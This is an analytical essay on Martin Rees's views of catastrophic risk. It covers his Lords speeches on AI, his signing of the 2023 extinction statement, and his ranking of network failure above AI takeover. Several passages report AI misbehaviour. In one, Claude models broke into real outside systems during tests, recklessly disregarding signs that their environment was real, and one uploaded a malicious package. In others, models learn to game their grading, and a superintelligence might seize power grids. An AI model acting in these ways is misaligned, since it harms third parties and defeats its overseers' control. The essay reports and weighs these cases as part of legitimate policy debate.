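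The condition about consciousness is also fairly recent. In his Edge essay, Rees wrote that once robots could understand their surroundings as well as we do, we would have no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people. By 2018 he thought it was an open question whether such machines would be conscious, and he made his whole attitude depend on the answer. This was an improvement, because a machine could behave intelligently without feeling anything, but nobody knows how to test whether a machine is conscious.

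Rees asks why we should not welcome the rule of conscious machines. Even conscious machines might be cruel, or might get rid of us to make room for themselves. Hanson complained that Rees did not engage with the many people who disagree with him. One reader of Overcoming Bias could not imagine an argument against welcoming the machines. Another argued that we are humans, we like humans, and a world full of more capable machines might have no room for us.

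The two attitudes are therefore compatible as values, but they are hard to reconcile as forecasts. In his chapter on space, Rees writes that inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within "one or two more centuries". If he believes that, the most important task is to make sure the change is gradual and people survive it, but he writes very little in the book about how to do so. He relies heavily on the distance between Earth and Mars where he ought to make an argument about controlling AI.

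### Why AI moved up his list

Progress in machine learning best explains the near-term dangers. Rees updated his examples as the technology advanced. In 2014 they were Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM machine that won a television quiz. In December 2015 he added a DeepMind program that had worked out how to play old Atari games without knowing the rules. After AlphaGo's victory, he explained in the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond* how AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue. His worry about opaque decisions follows from this kind of learning and is absent from the Harvard lecture. He reports in *On the Future* that AlphaGo succeeded several years earlier than its creators had expected, which made them more confident about the speed of progress.

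Machine learning does not explain Rees's interest in AI takeover. He had mentioned superintelligent computers in 2003, and his passage about a machine that goes rogue hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, despite major changes in the technology.

His colleagues at CSER probably did more to bring that subject forward. In 2012 they used Good's argument to introduce the centre in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Two years later Rees made the same argument and credited Good by name. The idea was in his book nine years before the centre existed, so they cannot have given it to him, but he was now discussing it with people who took it very seriously. Their influence had limits, and biology still came first on his own list. When he spoke to Scientific American as a co-founder in 2015, he described AI experts as split between those who expected human-level AI before mid-century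 and those who thought it remote, and said he hoped CSER would help them agree.

The texts contain less evidence that Bostrom influenced Rees. *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and Rees did not mention it in the Harvard lecture that November, although he had already endorsed it. He said in the lecture that a machine's goals might be "orthogonal" to human wishes. Bostrom uses "orthogonality" for his thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but physicists also use "orthogonal" often. In December 2015 Rees presented the rogue machine as Bostrom's speculation, in nearly the same words he had used a year earlier without naming Bostrom. In *On the Future* he attributed the fear only to "some scientists".

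## What he has said about AI in Parliament and in public since 2018

A few weeks after *On the Future* came out, Rees spoke in a Lords debate on AI. As in the book, he said much more about jobs than about machines beyond human control. In May 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. He has since told the Lords twice that talk of extinction may be overdone, and that he worries more about the networks that modern life depends on.

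### The speech of November 2018

On 19 November 2018 the Lords debated the report of Lord Clement-Jones's committee on AI. In that debate, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, Rees repeated several passages from his book, including ones on opaque decisions and on the difficulty of replacing plumbers and gardeners with machines. He went further than the book on privacy, asking peers whether they would be happy for a stranger on a train to identify them by facial recognition, or for a machine to write emails that seemed to come from them. On cyberattack he relied on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the report that Shahar Avin of CSER had helped to lead earlier that year.

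His most practical proposal was for more computer-literate carers to help people who cannot cope with computers. He described a disabled person living alone who has to claim benefits and order basic supplies online, and is stuck when something goes wrong. He asked the minister whether "the earnings of robots" could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare.

Rees gave superintelligence a few sentences near the end. He said that if machines ever learned to understand people, their faster thinking could give them advantages over us, but that they might never learn to. He did not mention extinction. That was a reasonable balance in 2018, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page.

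### Signing the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The group checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

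Rees also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists him as "Professor of Physics, Cambridge University", among the notable figures who are not AI scientists. Other signatories include Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER with him, and two of the centre's first advisers, David Chalmers and Max Tegmark.

Less than eight weeks later, on 24 July, the Lords debated advanced AI. Rees said that "excited headlines" had quoted experts on human extinction, and that "this may be scaremongering". He did not mention that he had signed the statement behind many of those headlines. He thought the misuse or malfunction of AI could be a threat on the scale of a pandemic, but he was more concerned about the failure of networks such as the electricity grid, GPS and the internet than about a takeover by superintelligence. He wanted developers to test new algorithms before release as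 thoroughly as drug companies test medicines. He warned that big technology companies might move between countries to escape regulation, as they do to escape tax.

Rees said much the same on 4 June 2026, in a debate titled *AI Regulation Bill* (Rees, 2026). Despite the title, no bill was before the House. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, had asked whether there was a case for one, and most speakers had about two minutes. Rees said that Hinton's talk of extinction "may be an exaggeration". He now feared the "sabotage" of networks as well as their breakdown. He said that AI's effects on work needed national regulation. But because he did not say whether Parliament should pass a single AI law, and left out his earlier proposal for testing, his 2023 speech is more useful to anyone drafting a law.

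| Date | Occasion | On extinction or takeover | His main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Lords speech | Faster machines might gain advantages over people, if they ever understood them | Jobs, privacy, opaque decisions, cyberattack |
| May 2023 | Public statement | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | The statement covers nothing else |
| July 2023 | Lords speech | Talk of extinction "may be scaremongering" | Network failure, jobs, the power of big companies |
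| 2024 or later | Podcast interview | "Very skeptical" about takeover | Engineered pathogens, network failure |
| June 2026 | Lords speech | Talk of extinction "may be an exaggeration" | Breakdown or sabotage of networks |

The podcast was Keen On America. Its host, Andrew Keen, had interviewed Hinton the day before and presented Rees as taking a quite different view.

Rees's worry about networks predates the AI systems that peers were discussing. In his Christmas essay of 2015, he compared a breakdown in electricity or supply chains to the financial crash of 2008, and warned that social media could spread panic "at the speed of light". By 2017 he had added "economic contagion" to that sentence, and by 2026 "psychic" contagion too. He seems to have fitted AI into an existing argument about fragile societies, which may be why his verdict on it changed so little between 2023 and 2026.

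### Whether he can both sign and doubt

Someone can consistently think an outcome unlikely and still want governments to make it a priority. Suppose there is an even chance that a pandemic will kill 20 million people in the coming decades. The expected toll is 10 million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a one in 800 chance of it has the same expected toll. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent could call it very unlikely and still rank it well above that pandemic.

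Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, made a similar point when he opened the July 2023 debate (Hansard (2023)). He cited the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that the worst cases of climate change justify spending large sums now even if they are not the most likely. Ravensdale wanted governments to treat superintelligence the same way.

Somebody who has no firm opinion on the risk can also reason like this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had always worried more about climate change than about AI, and did not know how worried about AI he ought to be, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives on average. The weak point of this argument is that nobody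 knows how much such research would lower the risk.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, also signed the 2023 statement, although he doubted that AI would cause extinction, but he came to regret it. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read the statement as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Rees may have read it the same way, since he told the Lords that AI could be a threat on the scale of a pandemic, but this is a generous reading of a statement about the risk of extinction.

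Rees's doubts are therefore compatible with his signature, but the word "scaremongering" is hard to defend. The Center for AI Safety published the statement to get people talking about the most severe risks, and Rees had signed it. He was probably objecting to the headlines rather than the statement. He should still have told the House that he had signed, because peers would have learned that a person can take the risk seriously without expecting the worst.

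### How a network failure spreads

A cascading failure can be described with one number. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, and each of those does the same. If R is less than one, the average total from a single initial failure is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

When R is 0.5, one failure leads to a total of two. The total rises to 10 when R is 0.9 and to 100 when R is 0.99. Once R reaches one, failures can keep spreading until almost everything has failed. Making systems slightly more dependent on one another can therefore make the worst breakdowns far larger, and people may not notice the change because nothing fails on most days.

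AI can make such breakdowns more likely by reducing the skill and time an attacker needs to cause the first failure. It can also raise R by adding dependencies. In a debate on 8 January 2026, the Green peer Lady Bennett described a trial of a flood prediction service for six river catchments in Northumberland (Hansard (2026)). She thought AI might be good at this, but the service needs electricity and data, and a storm that causes a flood can cut off both. But AI might lower R by managing networks better. Rees told the Lords in 2018 and 2023 that AI was good at handling electricity grids and traffic, but he did not weigh this against the danger of depending on it.

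He told Keen On America that society could collapse within "two or three days" of a network failure. Order lasted longer than that in Bennett's other example, a power cut in Berlin that January. It hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, and many of them had no electricity from Saturday to Wednesday, although it helped that the rest of the city had power. In April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, which is much closer to what Rees has in mind, but engineers restored most of the supply within a day. A sabotaged grid with damaged equipment would take longer to repair, and a worldwide failure would leave nobody outside to help. These cases suggest that how long a blackout lasts matters more than how large it is at the start.

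A network failure could also do far more harm if a government mistook its cause or retaliated. In CSER's *Martin Rees Q&A*, an interview reprinted from the Observer, Rees said that, according to a 2012 American defence report, a foreign cyberattack on the grid in the eastern United States would merit a nuclear response. Such escalation is probably the most plausible way for the danger he ranks first to become as deadly as the one he ranks below it.

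### Testing his ranking on the events of 2026

The October 2026 scare over PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, supports Rees's fear of shared weaknesses. On 21 October PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

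The flaws were dangerous because so many websites had them at once, even without one site bringing down another. Yet by 26 October attackers had succeeded only against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, and nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). AI had also helped defenders discover the flaws. The episode shows how a widespread failure might start, but it came nowhere near causing a breakdown of society.

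Banks share software in much the same way. In an article that DebateUS reposted, Tobias Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar of the International Monetary Fund warned in May 2026 that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave financial institutions short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

Another set of incidents supports both fears that Rees compares. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, or contrary to what it wants its models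 to do, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Rees would see this as a malfunction that damaged other people's networks, while someone who fears a takeover would see capable models doing serious things that their developer did not intend and did not stop in time. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and there is no sign that the models were trying to gain lasting control. The incidents are therefore better evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of a model than that a model would try to seize power. They also show that Rees's two dangers overlap. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in January 2026 that a superintelligent system with superhuman hacking skills could seize power grids, financial systems and communications. A takeover might well begin with the networks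 Rees wants to protect, so making them more secure would help against both dangers.

The direct evidence on AI takeover is mostly expert opinion, and some of it is now very alarming. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

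Other experts disagree. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, pointed out in January 2026 that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thought superintelligence was a long way off and did not expect it to come from language models. Strasburger claimed that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In that year's best-known survey, just under half did, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

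Even the survey's median of 5 per cent is a problem for Rees's view that a network breakdown is more concerning than an AI takeover. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide network breakdown that kills 100 million people. That is 10 million deaths on average. A takeover that killed everyone would cause the same average number of deaths if its chance were one in 800, and 5 per cent is 40 times that. Rees could well be right that a breakdown is more likely and still be wrong to be more concerned about it. He has not given a probability for either, so it is unclear whether he thinks a takeover is almost impossible or merely less likely.

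One reason for his doubts is that he expected progress in AI to slow down. In a short video from late 2024, which Kundu summarised in *TL;DR Shorts* for the company Digital Science, he said that technologies tend to improve quickly and then level off. The first Moon landing came only 12 years after Sputnik, but human spaceflight then made little progress, and airliners have barely changed since the jumbo jet. AI may yet level off too, but it has not done so in the two years since, as its results in mathematics show. The comparison with spaceflight was weak from the start, because governments stopped paying for Moon landings once the race was over, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving AI.

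Rees's values may also make an AI takeover seem less terrible to him than to most people. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of a podcast on what might succeed humanity, Faggella reports Rees's view that the real tragedy would be losing the chance to create a more diverse and capable future, rather than losing our species. If that is his view, he might not consider a takeover by conscious machines a complete loss. He did not make this argument in his Lords speeches on AI.

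On the evidence of 2026, Rees is right that network failures are the more immediate danger, but he is no longer justified in treating AI takeover as science fiction, as he did again that June.

### The debate on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Hansard (2026) records speeches by ten peers and a minister, but none by Rees. About half of the ten peers supported a moratorium or a ban. Hunt cited the treaty against chemical weapons as a precedent, and Clement-Jones cited the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Clement-Jones said every country had signed the agreement within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Both precedents concern things that countries could give up without losing much, which may not be true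 of superintelligence.

Those who had doubts about the proposal did not deny the danger. Lady Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump's government would not agree to it. Tarassenko called it unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI. Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, wanted measured regulation with other countries. The minister, Lady Lloyd, did not commit to a moratorium and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use.

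Rees's absence from the debate on 8 January does not show what he thinks of a moratorium. In his own speeches, he is closest to Tarassenko and Patel in wanting regulation, and to Bennett in worrying first about whether society could withstand a breakdown. He differs most clearly from Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, who opened the debate by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and asked the government to prevent its development in Britain and seek a worldwide ban. Both men were able to sign the same one-sentence statement in 2023 because it committed them to so little.

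In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted (UnHerd, 2026). ControlAI had also supported Hunt and Fairfax in their debates.

### Atom bombs, viruses and data centres

In June 2026 Rees repeated his contrast between atom bombs, which require large facilities that inspectors can monitor, and engineered viruses, and he grouped cybercrime with the viruses. He credited the "Atomic Energy Authority", presumably meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. He did not say whether AI is more like the bomb or the viruses.

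Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, explained in the debate of 8 January that the most advanced AI systems depend on special chips, which are made with scarce lithography machines and used in massive data centres. Governments could watch or restrict any of these, and in this respect AI is like nuclear weapons. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Three weeks later, however, another Conservative, Lord Markham, argued that superintelligence would take fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might develop it undetected. He added that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they are hard to conceal.

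Markham is probably wrong about who could build such a system, at least with present methods, because training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips. But a trained model is a file, which people can copy, unlike enriched uranium. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The companies behind open models also need data centres, so inspectors could in principle find them, but no inspector can get the weights back once a company has published them.

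Inspecting a data centre would also be harder than inspecting a nuclear plant. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. In June 2026, Patel asked the minister whether international rules should sort AI systems by risk, as the rules for atomic energy do, instead of treating all algorithms alike (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Inspectors could then concentrate on the few largest projects.

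British policy does not yet do this. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, complained in the June debate that the government had promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models and had still not legislated (Hansard (2026)). Regulating AI where people use it suits the danger Rees fears most, because regulators can require the operator of a power grid to keep it secure whatever software an attacker has. This approach does little about a model that becomes dangerous before anyone outside its developer uses it.

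A criminal who wants to attack a power grid may need only a free model that is a few months old, so controls on data centres would probably not stop him. An AI takeover, if one is possible, would more likely begin with one of the most powerful models, which only a few companies can build. By Rees's own comparison, governments could therefore control the danger of takeover more easily than the danger from criminals, so Parliament has reason to spend time on takeover even if he is right that it is unlikely.

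## What his scientific standing did for the subject

Other people had already said most of what Rees tells the Lords about AI, viruses and power grids, and many of them know more about these topics than he does. His research bears directly on only one of the dangers he discusses, the decay of the vacuum, and he helped to show that the risk was negligible. His main contribution to the subject may therefore be his reputation. He used it to get an unfamiliar cause into the press, recommend other people's work, attract colleagues and donors, and interest politicians, with uneven results.

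### In the press

In March 2013 the journal Science published Rees's editorial "Denial of Catastrophic Risks". He argued that people worry too much about small hazards and too little about disasters that have not happened yet, a case he repeated that September at the British Science Festival. He took little comfort from humanity's survival of storms and plagues over thousands of years, because the man-made threats are so new. He was right, since a few decades without catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. He ended the editorial by announcing that a group in Cambridge planned to study which threats were real and which could stay in the "sci-fi bin".

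Journals peer-review research papers but not editorials, and an unknown author would have struggled to get a page of Science for this argument. Below its report of the festival speech, The Independent printed short biographies of a "distinguished panel" of five (Rees, Price, Tallinn, Hawking and the ecologist Robert May) and a list of six possible disasters. Only May's biography mentions research on any of the six, and a reader could easily have mistaken the panel's eminence for expertise.

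### Endorsements

Rees was president of the Royal Society when he wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press in 2008. He began with a lecture in which the young H. G. Wells said that nobody could show why some disaster should not end the human race, then discussed the physicists who started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after Hiroshima. This linked a new field to respected predecessors. The contributors included Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist whose writing had alarmed Tallinn the year before. Yudkowsky probably gained more than Wilczek did from appearing in a book that Rees had introduced, though the publisher's reputation also gave the book credibility.

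In 2014 he endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on its cover. He wrote that people inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction "may think again after reading this original and well-argued book", but he did not call a takeover likely. This is a good way for a non-specialist to use his standing, because he was asking people to read the argument rather than take his word for the conclusion.

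How much an endorsement should count depends on how often the endorser says no. Suppose, for illustration, that Rees would praise 80 per cent of the sound books that publishers send him and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. His praise should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a book is sound from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. If he would praise 70 per cent of the unsound ones, the estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent. There is no public count of the books he has declined to endorse.

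His 2014 endorsement is also hard to reconcile with his later statements. By 2023 he was telling the Lords that talk of extinction might be scaremongering. Anyone who took AI takeover more seriously because of the endorsement should give his later doubts the same weight, but far fewer people will have read them in a Lords debate than saw the endorsement on a bestseller's cover.

### Colleagues and money

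CSER's founders had said that they meant to draw on Cambridge's reputation, and Rees's own reputation served the same purpose. For example, Rees probably recruited May, who became an adviser to the centre, as the two had moved in the same circles for years. May was a former government chief scientist and Rees's immediate predecessor as president of the Royal Society. He had also studied how infectious diseases spread, so he knew a good deal about the kind of disaster that Rees feared most.

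Money was harder to get than advisers, since joining a list takes an eminent scientist little effort, whereas a research council has to compare a proposal with its rivals. In September 2013 Rees told The Independent that the response to the proposal had been "remarkably wide, and remarkably positive", and he hoped to announce major funding later that year. The large grants did not come until 2015, after the European Research Council had turned down a bid that carried his name.

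### In government

Rees owes his seat in the Lords to his scientific career, and the seat allowed him to propose the committee on extreme risks. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, said in the House of Lords debate of January 2023 that he had joined "encouraged by some of the writing" of Lord Rees, especially *On the Future*. He had hoped the committee would deal with extreme and existential risks, particularly those from new technologies such as AI.

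This evidence is unusually direct, because a politician named a book and something he did partly because of it, but it has limits. Clement-Jones had already chaired an inquiry into AI, so he did not need Rees to interest him in the subject. Peers also tend to compliment one another, and later in the speech he said he was giving the book "another plug". He praised Rees's writing, not the offices Rees had held, although those offices must have helped the book find readers.

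Like Rees, Clement-Jones also argued for looking further ahead. He interrupted the minister, Lady Neville-Rolfe, to ask whether the government would assess risks more than five years away. She conceded that the main focus was on the next five years, but sympathised with his point and offered to discuss it later.

Others with at least as much authority were giving the government similar advice. Clement-Jones quoted Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, as saying that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Neville-Rolfe credited both the committee and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering for the changes to the national risk assessment. Ministers might well have made the same changes even if Rees had never proposed a committee.

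### Whether his standing is good evidence

Most people cannot check claims about virology or machine learning themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. There is a reasonable case for trusting Rees. His 1983 argument about the vacuum has survived decades of criticism with only a small correction. He pursues rival theories, relies on specialists and usually reports their disagreements. He also has no product to sell, which matters most for AI, because many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the technology's dangers to make it sound powerful.

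Rees has a mild conflict of interest. He sells books about catastrophe, and in 2013 he was warning the public about neglected dangers while seeking money for a centre to study them. This conflict cannot explain why he gave the same warnings in 2003, nine years before the centre existed.

Critics can object that Rees has made some of his boldest claims, including the one he bet on, about biology, a field in which he admits he is not an expert. His best defence is that specialists have their own interests. A virologist who works on dangerous viruses may lose funding or freedom if the public becomes alarmed, and Rees will not. But his career in cosmology is little help in judging who is right when Marc Lipsitch and Derek Smith disagree about whether an experiment is worth the risk. Rees's concern is therefore good evidence that serious biologists are worried, but much weaker evidence that their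 worry is justified.

Rees's fame in cosmology also does not show that he can forecast events on Earth. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and soon finding out which were wrong. Cosmologists seldom get such quick feedback, and Rees waited a long time for his work on the microwave background to be tested. His record on technology is mixed, and he says that scientists are poor forecasters. He can answer, as with the even odds, that most of his proposals do not need an accurate forecast. But his view that network failure is more worrying than AI takeover does depend on how likely each is.

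An author's fame may also protect a weak estimate from scrutiny. At least two reviewers of the 2003 book doubted the even odds within months, but other people still repeated the figure. In *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, Yetman (2026) told readers of the website Sciencing in November 2026 about the even odds "that we'd survive the century". This repeats the old confusion between the survival of humanity and the survival of civilisation. The headline does not name Rees, so the figure now gets attention partly without his name.

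Hut and Rees published their reasoning and figures in the vacuum paper, which allowed Tegmark and Bostrom to find the gap in the argument and estimate how much it mattered. Critics had much less to check in Rees's even odds, because he had not derived them from anything. His fame did not prevent scrutiny in either case, but it gave wide circulation to a number that nobody could check. He could have reduced the harm by saying more prominently how little basis the number had.

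### What would have happened without him

Nobody can observe the history of the subject without Rees. The nearest substitute is to look at what other people did without his help.

| What Rees did | What others did without him |
|---|---|
| Wrote *Our Final Century*, 2003 | John Leslie published a book on human extinction in 1996, and Bill Joy warned of small groups with powerful technology in 2000 |
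| Co-founded CSER, 2012 | Bostrom's institute opened at Oxford in 2005 |
| Endorsed *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August |
| Proposed the Lords committee of 2020–2021 | A second committee reached similar conclusions in 2026 |

These comparisons suggest that the subject would exist without him, but they do not show how large or respectable it would be. Some of the people in the right-hand column may have benefited from his work, since the second committee, for example, could read the first one's report. Other causes also coincided with his efforts. CSER's big grants arrived the year after *Superintelligence*, and the Lords set up the committee during a pandemic. Even Clement-Jones could not have known whether he would have joined anyway.

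If Rees mainly made things happen sooner, he deserves credit for the time gained, not for everything that followed. Suppose CSER would have opened three years later without him. It had no postdoctoral researchers of its own until its third year, so the loss in research would have been modest. The loss would have been greater if the later centre had studied only AI, because several of CSER's projects on volcanoes, climate and biology might then never have started.

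### The mathematicians' letter

In September 2026 a group of mathematicians tried to use the standing of the Royal Society itself. On the 16th, 42 of its fellows and foreign members wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse, who had first taken the post in 2010 as Rees's successor. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and what it meant for humanity and civilisation, and urged the Society to treat the situation as an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

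The mathematicians claimed a kind of authority on AI that Rees lacks, because they could judge its progress in their own field. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that many people wonder whether the alarm is just company hype, but mathematicians can see the speed of progress independently.

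To support that claim, the 42 stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians and also a fellow, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. Excluding such people makes a letter more independent but also leaves out some of those who know the models best.

The signatories' expertise covers only part of their argument. Kovalenko (2026), in *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Times Higher Education article, reports that they took the progress in mathematics as a reason to expect rapid progress elsewhere, including in hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. This inference is stronger for some fields than for others. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can practise on a huge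 number of problems and learn at once which answers are right. Breaking into a test computer gives similarly quick feedback, but making a virus requires slow laboratory experiments. Even fast progress in all these fields would not by itself show how likely a catastrophe is, and the mathematicians, like Rees, are outsiders on that question.

Forty-two signatures are better evidence than one, but they probably amount to only a handful of independent judgements, because the fellows had seen the same few results and many of them know one another. If one fellow's concern would raise the odds that the danger is serious by half, 42 independent judgements would raise them by a factor of 1.5⁴², or about 25 million, which would settle the question. It would also help to know how many fellows saw the letter and declined to sign.

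The letter asked the Society to use its authority with the government and the media. According to Kovalenko, it contained no plan for regulation and did not propose a moratorium. CSER's founders had hoped to use Cambridge's reputation in a similar way, but they were asking for a research centre. An academy that declares an emergency is giving a verdict, which is harder to withdraw than a request for a centre.

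### The Society's answer

Nurse does not seem to have replied in public, and there is no sign that the Society has declared an emergency. A conference, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", followed at the Society's London headquarters on 29 October. About 300 people attended and about 700 more watched online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted whether this was the response the signatories had wanted. By then another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter.

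The conference may not have been a response to the letter, since Green, one of the letter's main advocates, organised it with his Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reported that they had convened it because of recent events in mathematics. Green opened the meeting by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat".

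The Society published a summary note on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, quotes the Society's description of it. The speakers discussed AI's use in making discoveries and checking proofs, the continuing importance of human understanding, and the effects on publishing, recognition and young researchers. The description does not mention extinction or an emergency. DeMillo welcomed the note as a sign that institutions now recognise how automated proofs could affect the way mathematicians check and discuss one another's work. That is a real problem for mathematics, but the 42 had written about civilisation as a whole.

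The Society had good reason not to declare an emergency just because 42 fellows asked it to. Its statements are influential partly because it usually studies a question before taking a position, and its other fellows may disagree. But it could have commissioned a quick review of the evidence by specialists in AI, biology and security. Unlike a conference on the future of mathematics, such a review would have tested the parts of the argument that mathematicians cannot vouch for.

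Rees does not seem to have taken a public position on the letter. As a cosmologist, he was unlikely to sign a mathematicians' letter, so his silence is weak evidence of his view. His earlier statements on extinction could be read as supporting or opposing it. As a former president of the Society, he could have drawn attention to the letter by supporting it, or explained why he disagreed.
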